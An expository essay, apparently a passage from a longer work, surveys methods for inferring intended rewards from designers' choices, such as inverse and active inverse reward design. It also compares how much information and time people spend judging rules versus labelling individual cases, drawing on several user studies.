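An owner who reads the rule "put away toys" knows what should happen to a blue toy car. The weights in a reward function are harder to interpret because their effect depends on the agent's other options. Suppose a robot earns three points for each toy in the box and loses one for each metre it travels. It will put away a toy that takes two metres of travel and leave one that takes four. To choose between reward functions, a person has to work out what each would make the agent do, or see the resulting behaviour.

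### The designer's choice as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain no lava, so she doesn't think of it. A robot that takes her reward literally may later drive through lava.

*Inverse reward design* treats the reward that Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if the resulting behaviour does well, by her own standards, in the training environment:

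P(w | r*) ∝ exp(β E[r*(ξ) | w]).

The true reward is r*, and w stands for the weights Alice wrote. The expectation E is the average true reward of the behaviour that w produces in training. The number β measures her skill. If β is zero, she is equally likely to write any reward, and when β is large, she almost always writes the best one available. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, P(r* | w) ∝ P(w | r*) P(r*).

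No trajectory in training touches lava, so Alice was equally likely to write the reward function she did whether the true reward heavily penalises lava or ignores it. Her choice therefore doesn't change the relative probabilities of these two possibilities, and the robot remains uncertain about lava. To act safely, it samples several plausible rewards and takes the path whose lowest score under any of them is highest.

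In simulations, this robot avoided lava that the literal robot drove into. It avoided lava even without a lava detector, though less reliably when Alice's reward depended on a terrain classifier that could mistake lava for something else. The same caution would make it avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving the problem.

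### A question about two bad rewards

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) developed such questions in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. Alice sees a short list of reward functions and says which is best in the training environment. The method then updates the probabilities with the formula above and chooses the next list.

In their example, Alice is designing an assistant that books flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. The prices and choices in the example imply these three flights:

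| Price | Stops | Overnight? | Total cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | yes | $14 |
| $7 | 0 | yes | $10 |
| $8 | 1 | no | $13 |

Alice first writes a reward that counts only the price, and the assistant picks the $6 flight. She adds a penalty of 5 for each stop, and it picks the $7 flight. That flight is the best one, so she thinks she has finished. She has forgotten about overnight flights, because the assistant never wrongly picked one. If it later chooses between a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime flight, both nonstop, it will buy the overnight one, although Alice would rather pay the extra $2.

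We can learn little about this preference from her finished reward. Let s be the number of dollars she would pay to avoid a stop, and o the number she would pay to avoid flying overnight. If she never makes mistakes, then s is more than 1 because she prefers the $7 flight to the $6 one, and 7 + o is less than 8 + s because she prefers the $7 flight to the $8 one. Both conditions can hold when o is zero, so she might not mind flying overnight at all.

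The method therefore has Alice compare two rewards that ignore stops. One depends only on price and leads to the $6 flight, while the other depends only on whether a flight is overnight and leads to the $8 flight. Neither leads to the best flight, but Alice prefers the second reward because the $8 flight is $1 better for her overall than the $6 one. Both flights have one stop, so her answer implies that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her.

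The formula also allows for mistakes. If β is 0.5 and each dollar counts as one unit of reward, Alice gives this answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62 per cent. Someone otherwise like her who doesn't mind overnight flights would give it 27 per cent of the time. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the answer raises the probability that Alice dislikes overnight flights from 50 to 70 per cent.

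### Choosing what to ask

The method chooses the question with the highest expected *information gain*:

I = H(answer) − E[H(answer | r*)].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what Alice will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain given her true reward. Subtracting it stops the learner from asking questions she would answer almost at random. For the flight question, the gain is 0.99 − 0.90, or about 0.09 bits. If Alice never made mistakes, the gain would be a full bit.

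Several choices from short lists can reveal more than one choice from a long list. If Alice chooses once from all N rewards, a perfect answer shows only which is best, so there are N possible results. If she compares them in pairs, her answers can reveal their complete order, which has N! possible results. For four rewards, that is 24 possible results instead of four.

Finding the best list of five rewards from a pool of 100 would mean evaluating about 75 million lists. Mindermann and colleagues instead add one reward at a time, which takes roughly 500 evaluations. In their tests, this did as well as searching 10,000 random lists. They also compute the behaviour for every reward in the pool beforehand, so the designer doesn't have to wait.

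A *feature query* asks the designer to set a few weights while the others stay fixed. For example, the assistant could fix the weight on price at −1 and the weight on stops at zero, then give Alice a slider for the overnight penalty. If she sets it below 2, the assistant picks the $6 flight, and if she sets it above 2, it picks the $8 flight. Alice only has to decide which flight she prefers, without working out her exact penalty. One question can cover hundreds of reward functions. The learner chooses which weights to ask about and can choose the values of the fixed ones.

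### Results with simulated designers

In Mindermann and colleagues' experiments, a program that knew the true reward answered all the questions in place of a person. It generated its answers from the same formula that the learner used to interpret them, with the same β of 0.5. The learner's model of its designer was therefore exactly right, which it wouldn't be with a real person.

They tested the method in two settings. In one, an agent chose among 100 flights with 20 features each. In the other, Chilly World, it moved around a 10 × 10 grid with walls and 20 objects, approaching hot objects and avoiding cold ones. Each experiment used 20 questions, and most included a million possible true rewards. The main measure was *regret*, the true reward that the agent lost in new environments by not knowing exactly what the designer wanted.

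To compare lists of different lengths, the researchers reduced the set to 10,000 rewards, so that full inverse reward design could include all of them. Longer lists were better for the first question, but small lists did better than full inverse reward design after as few as five questions. By then the designer had mostly identified the best behaviour in training, and further progress depended on comparing worse behaviours. Choosing the questions actively also improved the results, and feature queries were effective even with a single free weight.

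The learner could also use the designer's answers to infer a true reward in which features interact, even though every reward on the list was a weighted sum. For instance, a traveller might mind a stop much more on an overnight flight.

The simulated designers chose from long lists as easily as from short ones, which Mindermann and colleagues call unrealistic. They also acknowledge that it can be hard to say which of two rewards is better when they produce very different bad behaviours. For example, one reward might make the tidying robot pack away the model ship but finish in ten minutes, while another spares the ship but makes the robot put the owner's socks in the toy box and block the doorway for an hour. The owner would have to weigh these unrelated faults against one another.

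The formula allows for mistakes when two behaviours are almost equally good, where a wrong answer does little harm. But if one behaviour is much better overall, the formula predicts that the owner will almost certainly notice, however many faults there are to compare. Choosing questions by information gain may even favour such comparisons, because the formula treats large differences in reward as easy to judge. Feature queries should reduce this problem by changing only a few weights at a time, but Mindermann and colleagues left tests with real designers to future work.

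### Asking in several environments

Questions about behaviour on a map without lava can't reveal how much the designer dislikes lava. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) therefore collects the environments an agent meets in use and asks the designer about them in batches. The designer sees the same list of reward functions for every environment in a batch but answers separately for each. The updated probabilities then carry over to the next batch.

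Liampas tested this on a 12 × 12 grid, again with simulated answers. With a single environment, the original method came close to the best performance after about 50 questions but never fully identified the true reward. The batch method did identify it:

| Environments per batch | Lists per batch | Lists needed | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

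The last column better measures the designer's effort. Liampas also tried asking for one answer per batch, but the probabilities did not converge on a reward. A reward can be best in one environment and worst in another, so a single answer is ambiguous. When each new batch had features that earlier batches lacked, the method needed about 40 answers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original method, because Liampas did not have enough computing power to run that method's better ways of choosing questions.

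Until the learner is sure of the reward, the agent plans cautiously. In the version that worked best, it subtracts the variance of the possible rewards from their average. Suppose a move is worth 4 points under half of the plausible rewards and −2 under the other half. Its average is 1 and its variance is 9, so it scores −8, and the agent prefers a move that is certain to earn 0. Liampas calls the extreme form of this caution "blindness to success", in which the agent ignores its goal and stays where it seems safe.

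### When practitioners read the rewards

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people choose between reward functions. All 11 participants had research experience in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards. In the task, an agent on a small grid had to avoid hunger but couldn't eat while thirsty. Participants saw 12 clips of behaviour, ranked from best to worst, then chose which of two reward functions better matched the ranking.

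When the 11 participants had only the reward functions and the ranked clips to go on, they picked the function that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time. Six did no better than chance, while three made no mistakes, so a single value of β would describe neither group well. The six spent longer on these choices than on choices with extra help, so lack of time doesn't explain their errors. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

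The extra help was a score called the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. It compares how a person and a reward function rank the same pairs of trajectories. Without ties, it is

(P − Q) / (P + Q),

where P is the number of pairs on which they agree and Q the number on which they disagree. Suppose a reward function for a car gives 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A drive with a 10 per cent chance of crashing then averages 4 points, which is better than staying parked. Most people would disagree. If they agree with the function on the other five of the six possible pairs, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

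Participants who saw this score chose correctly 93 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent when they also saw a chart of the two rankings. But the ranking came from the same performance measure the researchers used to decide which reward was better, so the score nearly revealed the answer, and a program could have picked the higher one. The 65 per cent figure is more informative about people's own judgment, though it doesn't directly apply to active inverse reward design, which can show the designer what each reward would make the agent do.

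A later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a feature query. Eleven practitioners adjusted all eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, trying to match an expert's preferences within 15 pairs of clips. After each change, they saw how the new reward scored every clip, and six of them also saw the alignment coefficient. Agents trained on those six practitioners' final rewards landed on the target pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points.

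Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it. Mindermann and colleagues would ask about only a few weights at a time, which should take less work. After seeing how much work the tuning took, the researchers in the later study developed a way to learn the reward directly from people's comparisons of trajectories.

### When people watch the behaviour

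Language models can now write reward functions as computer code, which may be even harder to judge by reading than a list of weights. Designers can instead train an agent on each function and show people the result. In *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes six reward functions, and a person watches videos of the six trained agents and picks the best and the worst. The model uses these choices to write six more. Five rounds and a final choice among the five winners take 49 comparisons.

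The person selects a reward function without reading it. With simulated preferences, this method matched the performance of older ones with less than a thirtieth as many comparisons. Yu and colleagues also report that it worked with real people, whose choices were less consistent. In one trial, people's choices helped train a simulated humanoid to jump in a stable, human-like way, which is hard to express as a formula.

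Training an agent for every candidate reward takes time, so few studies can let people revise a reward and immediately see its effect. Many candidates may also be useless. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, a 2026 study, participants judged whether videos matched a written specification. Sometimes only two of eight rewards of the simpler kind produced an agent that could finish a kitchen task.

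Some systems leave most of the choosing to another model. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) point out that reviewing every candidate by hand would largely defeat the purpose of automating the search. Their system uses a vision-language model to compare videos of racing agents in pairs, and a person comments only on the winner. It produced agents competitive with a champion-level racing program. However, all the human feedback came from one of the researchers, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well other people would choose.

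Comparing several faults at once is still difficult when people can watch the behaviour. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) address this by telling people what to look for. Suppose someone has shown a robot how to carry coffee, keeping it away from a laptop but paying little attention to how close it came to people. The robot infers that it has learned the first preference but not the second. It then shows the user two paths that differ mainly in their distance from a person, and asks them to focus on that distance.

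In a user study, both the choice of paths and the explanation significantly improved how well the robot recovered the intended reward, and they worked better together. But the robot assumes that the user follows the instruction completely. If the user picks a path because it stays further from the laptop, the robot will draw the wrong conclusion about people.

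## When does a judgment about a rule cost less than labels on cases?

A robot's owner who takes half a minute to choose among four rules may still save time, because a correct choice gives the robot as much information as two well-chosen labels. Whether it does depends on how long each answer takes, how often people get it wrong, and how much the robot learns from it. Information theory gives a way to combine the last two into bits per answer, and dividing that by the seconds per answer gives a fair way to compare the questions.

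### How much an answer is worth

Suppose the robot's four rules are equally likely, so that its uncertainty is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The owner picks the right rule with probability p, and a mistake is equally likely to land on any of the other three. After the answer, the chosen rule has probability p and each of the others has probability (1 − p)/3. The uncertainty that remains is

−p log₂ p − 3 × ((1 − p)/3) log₂((1 − p)/3) = H(p) + (1 − p) log₂ 3,

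where H(p), the binary entropy, is the same formula as in the earlier calculation for unreliable answers. Here it measures the robot's uncertainty about whether the owner chose correctly. The other term covers its uncertainty about which of the remaining three rules is right if the owner didn't. Subtracting both from the original 2 bits gives the information in the answer:

I = 2 − H(p) − (1 − p) log₂ 3.

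| How often the owner chooses correctly | Information per choice |
|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 0 bits |
| 40% | 0.08 bits |
| 50% | 0.21 bits |
| 70% | 0.64 bits |
| 90% | 1.37 bits |
| 100% | 2 bits |

The value of a choice falls quickly as mistakes become more common. An owner who is right 40 per cent of the time does much better than chance, but the robot would need about eight answers from that owner to gain as much as it would from one answer by an owner who is right 70 per cent of the time.

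A label on the red toy car on a table splits the four rules two against two. If the owner labels it correctly 90 per cent of the time, the label gives 1 − H(0.9), or 0.53 bits. A choice among the rules gives the same amount when p is about 0.66, so if both answers take equally long, the choice is better when the owner gets it right more than about two times in three. People who read the list of candidates fell short of that on all seven of PICK's problems, although text patterns and access policies are harder to read than "put away toys". If the best available label splits the rules three against one, as a label on the blue toy car on the floor does, it gives only 0.41 bits, and the owner needs to choose the right rule only 61 per cent of the time to match it.

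Choosing among rules will often take longer than labelling a toy. The accuracy the owner needs then rises steeply:

| Time to choose a rule, compared with one label | Accuracy needed to match a 90% accurate label |
|---|---|
| Half as long | 53% |
| Equally long | 66% |
| Twice as long | 83% |
| Three times as long | 94% |
| Four times as long | impossible |

The last row follows from the 2-bit limit, because even a perfect choice gives only 3.8 times as much information as one of these labels.

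A yes or no to a single proposed rule gives far less information. Suppose the robot proposes one of its four rules, and the owner accepts a correct rule 65 per cent of the time and a wrong one 35 per cent of the time, as in the earlier calculation about capture the flag. The answer gives 0.05 bits, about a tenth of what the label gives. To match the label, an owner would have to approve or reject about ten rules in the time it takes to label one toy car.

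Bits are a good measure for a learner that will keep asking questions, but for a robot that has to act straight away, a better measure is the probability that its best guess is right. After one 90 per cent accurate label, its best guess among the four rules is right 45 per cent of the time. After labels on both the red toy car and the red sock, it is right 81 per cent of the time. The owner has to choose the right rule 81 per cent of the time for a single choice to replace those two labels.

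### Asking the same person again

The formula assumes that the right rule is on the list, that the robot has no reason to favour any of the four, and that mistakes are spread evenly. If the robot is already 90 per cent sure of one rule and splits the rest equally among the other three, its uncertainty is 0.63 bits, so an answer can't provide more information than that on average.

Mistakes are also unlikely to be spread evenly across the wrong rules. An owner who means "toys on the floor" is more likely to pick "toys" by mistake than "red objects". A robot that knows which rules people confuse can also learn from wrong answers. In the extreme case, the four rules form two pairs and every mistake picks the other rule in the pair. A choice that is right 70 per cent of the time then gives 1.12 bits instead of 0.64, because it always identifies the pair. But the robot would need records of earlier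 mistakes to know which rules people confuse.

The assumption most likely to cause trouble is that repeated answers are independent. If the owner chooses correctly 70 per cent of the time and each answer is independent, asking twice gives 1.05 bits. If the owner repeats the first answer, asking twice gives the same 0.64 bits as asking once, and a robot that treats the second answer as new evidence becomes too confident. Repetition is the more realistic case when the owner has misunderstood a rule or, as with the model ship, forgotten an exception.

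Labels have a partial advantage here because the robot can ask about another object of the same kind. An owner who carelessly mislabels one red toy on a table may label the next one correctly. But if the owner is unsure whether toys on tables should count, the mistake will recur on every such toy.

### Two hundred judgments about words

In *Interactive Weak Supervision*, Boecking, Neiswanger and colleagues (2020) measured how long people took to judge a rule and to label a single case. In their text experiments, they trained a classifier to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Each rule gave a verdict only on reviews containing a particular word, such as "a review that contains *superb* is favourable". Researchers call such a rule a *labelling function*, and they call labelling a whole dataset with many of them *data programming*.

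A program generated the rules by pairing words with verdicts, leaving out very common and very rare words. The rest of the procedure had four steps:

1. Show a person one rule and ask whether it would do better than random guessing on the reviews it covers.
2. Use the answers so far to predict which of the remaining rules the person would approve, and ask next about the most promising one.
3. Combine the approved rules into a probable verdict for each review, using a statistical model that estimates how reliable each rule is without any correct labels.
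4. Train the classifier on those verdicts.

Nine people with a computer science background judged rules for Amazon product reviews and IMDB film reviews. They could look at four random documents that contained the word, but were told to consider the rule first and use the documents only if necessary. They could also skip a question.

| | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Time to judge a rule, median (mean) | 4.2 s (8.3 s) | 3.2 s (6.0 s) |
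| Time to label a review, median (mean) | 7.9 s (10.3 s) | 19 s (24.3 s) |
| Share of reviews that people mislabelled | about 2% | about 9% |
| Labels needed to match 200 rule judgments | about 600 | more than 1,000 |

The last row compares classifiers by how reliably they rank a favourable review above an unfavourable one. The labels in that row came from ordinary active learning, which selected the reviews with the least certain classifications.

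By a rough estimate from the mean times, 200 rule judgments on Amazon take about 28 minutes and 600 labels take about an hour and three quarters. On IMDB, the rule judgments take about 20 minutes and the labels take more than six and a half hours. Each rule judgment on Amazon replaced about three labels, so labelling would have been quicker only if people had spent more than 31 seconds on each rule.

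The real gap may have been wider, because the active learner received perfect labels from a program, while people mislabelled some reviews. But the classifier was a small network that started from word counts. A classifier built on a pretrained language model would probably need far fewer labels, because it already has some information about which words express approval.

Boecking and colleagues report that users made few mistakes when judging rules and tended to approve the accurate ones. After about 100 answers, classifiers trained on their judgments did nearly as well as classifiers trained with a simulated judge, which was given every rule's accuracy and approved those that were right at least 70 per cent of the time.

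Rule judgments were so valuable because each approved word provisionally labelled many reviews at once. The Amazon training set had 160,000 reviews, so a word that appears in 1 per cent of them gives 1,600 provisional labels. Film reviews are slow to label because they are long, but the time it takes to judge the word *superb* doesn't depend on the length of the reviews.

The time advantage disappeared when the rules were not expressed in words. In a similar experiment, users judged rules for deciding whether a photograph showed sports. Each rule gave the same label to a group of similar-looking photographs, and the only way to display the rule was to show some of them. Users saw a core cluster of about eight photographs on average, plus 15 others from the wider group. Judging a rule took 8.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds to label a single photograph. Users still judged these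 rules well, but each judgment had to be worth more than two labels to save time. If a robot showed its owner the objects a neural head would put away, the owner would likewise take longer to judge the rule than to label a single object.

### A useful rule can have exceptions

Boecking and colleagues asked people only whether a rule was useful, so an approved rule could have many exceptions. Users approved words such as *reason* and *decent* as signs of an unfavourable film review, though many favourable reviews must also contain them. A single favourable review containing *decent* would be a valid counterexample in an equivalence query, but it hardly affects whether the word predicts unfavourable reviews better than chance.

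The mathematics of combining rules explains why this weaker standard can be enough. Let α be the share of verdicts that a rule gets right on the reviews it covers, and l the share of all reviews that it covers. Boecking and colleagues show that the rule's value to the combined verdict depends on

(2α − 1) l.

A rule no more accurate than a coin toss (α = 0.5) contributes nothing. A word that is right 90 per cent of the time but appears in only 2 per cent of reviews contributes 0.016. A word that is right 65 per cent of the time contributes more, 0.03, because it appears in 10 per cent of reviews.

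If all m rules get equal weight and S is the sum of their contributions, the probability that the combined verdict on a review is correct is at least

1 − exp(−S² / 2m).

Forty rules that cover every review and are each right 70 per cent of the time have S = 16, so their combined verdict is right at least 95 per cent of the time. Real words cover far fewer reviews, so the guarantee is much weaker.

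Mistaken approvals also do less harm here than in an equivalence query, because other words can outvote a bad one.

The guarantee assumes, however, that the rules make their mistakes independently. Suppose the robot's owner agrees that being a toy, being small and being brightly painted are useful signs that something belongs in the box. The model ship is a small, brightly painted toy, so all three rules vote to put it away. Adding more useful rules doesn't help if they share an exception, and nobody asked the owner to think of exceptions.

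### When people have to write the rules

In the experiments on reviews, the program proposed every rule and people only judged them. Boecking and colleagues point out that people usually find it hard to write such rules themselves after the first few. One of their examples is a classifier for posts to an online discussion group about atheism. The name "Salman Rushdie" is an obvious clue once somebody suggests it, but a person writing rules may think of it only after happening to read a post that mentions him.

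Several well-known comparisons between rules and labels measure the harder task of writing rules, not judging them. In *Rule Writing or Annotation*, Ngai and Yarowsky compared two ways of building a program that finds simple noun phrases, such as "the man" in "The man ran". Seven graduate students marked the phrases in sentences, and a learning program trained on their labels. Seventeen advanced computer science students wrote patterns to mark the phrases automatically. Both groups had the same 100 correctly marked sentences as a guide.

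The learning program chose the sentences on which three versions of itself disagreed most, in ten batches of 50. A batch took 17 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds per sentence. The rule writers spent between one and a half and nine hours on their patterns.

Labelling gave better results than rule writing for every amount of time spent. The difference was statistically significant at 100 minutes (p < 0.02) and remained so until at least two and a half hours (p < 0.05). Beyond that, the rule writers' results varied too much for a firm conclusion. The comparison favoured the rule writers, because it included only the best six of the 17 but all seven labellers.

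When the labellers marked 100 new sentences, their F1 scores against the official answers ranged from 84 to 93 out of 100, and each trained program scored almost as well as the person who had trained it. Faster labellers tended to produce worse training data per sentence, but much of their disadvantage disappeared when Ngai and Yarowsky compared results per minute. It can therefore be reasonable to accept more errors in exchange for quicker answers, at least for a while.

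Much of the difficulty with rules came from how they interact. The program applied the patterns in order, so each new one could undo the effect of an earlier one, and the writer had to keep the whole list in mind. A labeller could treat each sentence separately. Sentences from several labellers were also easy to pool, whereas two people's lists of patterns were very difficult to combine. Someone who judges one ready-made word at a time avoids these difficulties.

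### What "error" means in the intensive-care study

In *Evaluation of a Data Annotation Platform for Large, Time-Series Datasets* (2023), Wac, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues asked intensive-care staff to mark the hours when a patient was being weaned off a ventilator. Twelve people labelled individual patients' records, and nine wrote sets of rules that a program applied to nearly two million hours of data. The average "error" was 12.28 per cent for labels and 30.65 per cent for rules.

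"Error" in these figures means the share of hours on which two participants' annotations differed, because the study had no correct answers to compare them with. Both figures come from a single patient's stay, the one labelled by the most people. Across all the shared stays, the averages were 15.94 per cent for labels and 33.78 per cent for rules, but only four stays had more than one labeller.

If each hour has one right answer, then whenever two people disagree, one of them is wrong, so the average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. For the single stay, the error rate is therefore at least 6 per cent for labels and 15 per cent for rules. The true rates could be much higher, because mistakes that everyone makes don't show up as disagreement.

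Only one clinician both labelled records and wrote rules, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from differences between the two groups. This clinician's rules disagreed with the clinician's own labels on 10.02 per cent of hours. Six of the other eight rule writers wrote rules that matched those labels more closely. One person is very little evidence, but the case illustrates how someone can recognise what they mean in a record and still fail to put it into a rule.

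The rule writers also relied on different information. Seven mainly used settings that clinicians choose, such as the ventilator's mode, and two mainly used measurements of the patient, such as heart rate. Many of the resulting differences cancelled out when Wac and colleagues took majority votes. For the single stay, the majority vote among the rule sets differed from the majority vote among the labellers on only 5.19 per cent of hours. Asking several people therefore helped in a way that asking one person repeatedly might not have.

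The participants considered rules a more practical way to annotate large datasets. The program took an average of 80 seconds to apply a rule set to all the data, but this excludes the participants' time. They first attended a 75-minute video call, then had a week to write and revise their rules. The study reports no comparable time for labelling, so it doesn't show which method took less work per correct annotation.

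### Comparisons since 2024

Language models have made rules easier to state, because people can now describe them in ordinary words. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) had 37 people with no programming experience build filters for unwanted YouTube comments. Each person spent 15 minutes on each of three methods: labelling comments, writing rules from lists of words, and writing instructions for GPT-4. The researchers then tested how well each filter matched its maker's preferences, using 100 comments that person had labelled beforehand.

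The three methods didn't differ significantly in accuracy, but they made different mistakes. When a filter built from word rules removed a comment, it was right 9.7 percentage points more often than a filter trained on labels. Filters built from written instructions caught 20.5 percentage points more of the unwanted comments than those trained on labels, and 23.2 points more than those built from word rules. A list of words misses whatever its writer didn't think of, whereas a language model can recognise similar comments without a complete list.

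Participants found labelling less demanding and less frustrating than writing rules or instructions. Some had preferences that they could apply to a comment but couldn't easily describe. One participant tried to write a rule against personal attacks on organisations by combining a list of attacking phrases with a list of organisations, but couldn't make the rule require that the attack target the organisation. Written instructions reached 95 per cent of their best overall score within five minutes on average, but people then struggled to improve them. Some pasted misclassified comments into their instructions as examples, which amounts to labelling.

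People's opinions about effort are less useful than measurements. In a test of *HEPHA* (2025), an image-labelling tool with rules that users can edit, 9 of 14 participants endorsed the editing features, and half strongly agreed that the tool saved time. But generating new rules took about 45 seconds per round, and two participants wanted this step faster. A fair measure of time per answer has to include this wait. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people revised written labelling instructions without correct labels to check against. Those who reviewed 10 cases per round were more satisfied with their performance than those who reviewed 50, possibly because they changed their rules very little.

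*DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared labelling, rule writing and a mixture of the two among 36 participants, all with a computer science background. Some labelled texts one at a time, some wrote rules in code, and the rest used a mixed system in which a language model suggested rules and labels that they could accept or correct. On 370 restaurant reviews, the coded rules raised accuracy quickly at first, then more slowly. By the end, both the people who labelled every review and those who used the mixed system had clearly more accurate results than the rule writers.

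The goal in that experiment was to label a fixed collection, so the work of labelling by hand grew in proportion to the collection's size. A good rule takes the same effort to write for 370 texts as for 10,000. When Li and colleagues moved to 10,000 short messages, labelling them all by hand became impractical, and the mixed system reached 85 per cent accuracy significantly faster. The experiment didn't separately time people's decisions to accept or reject a suggested rule, so it can't show how much of the saving came from judging rules.
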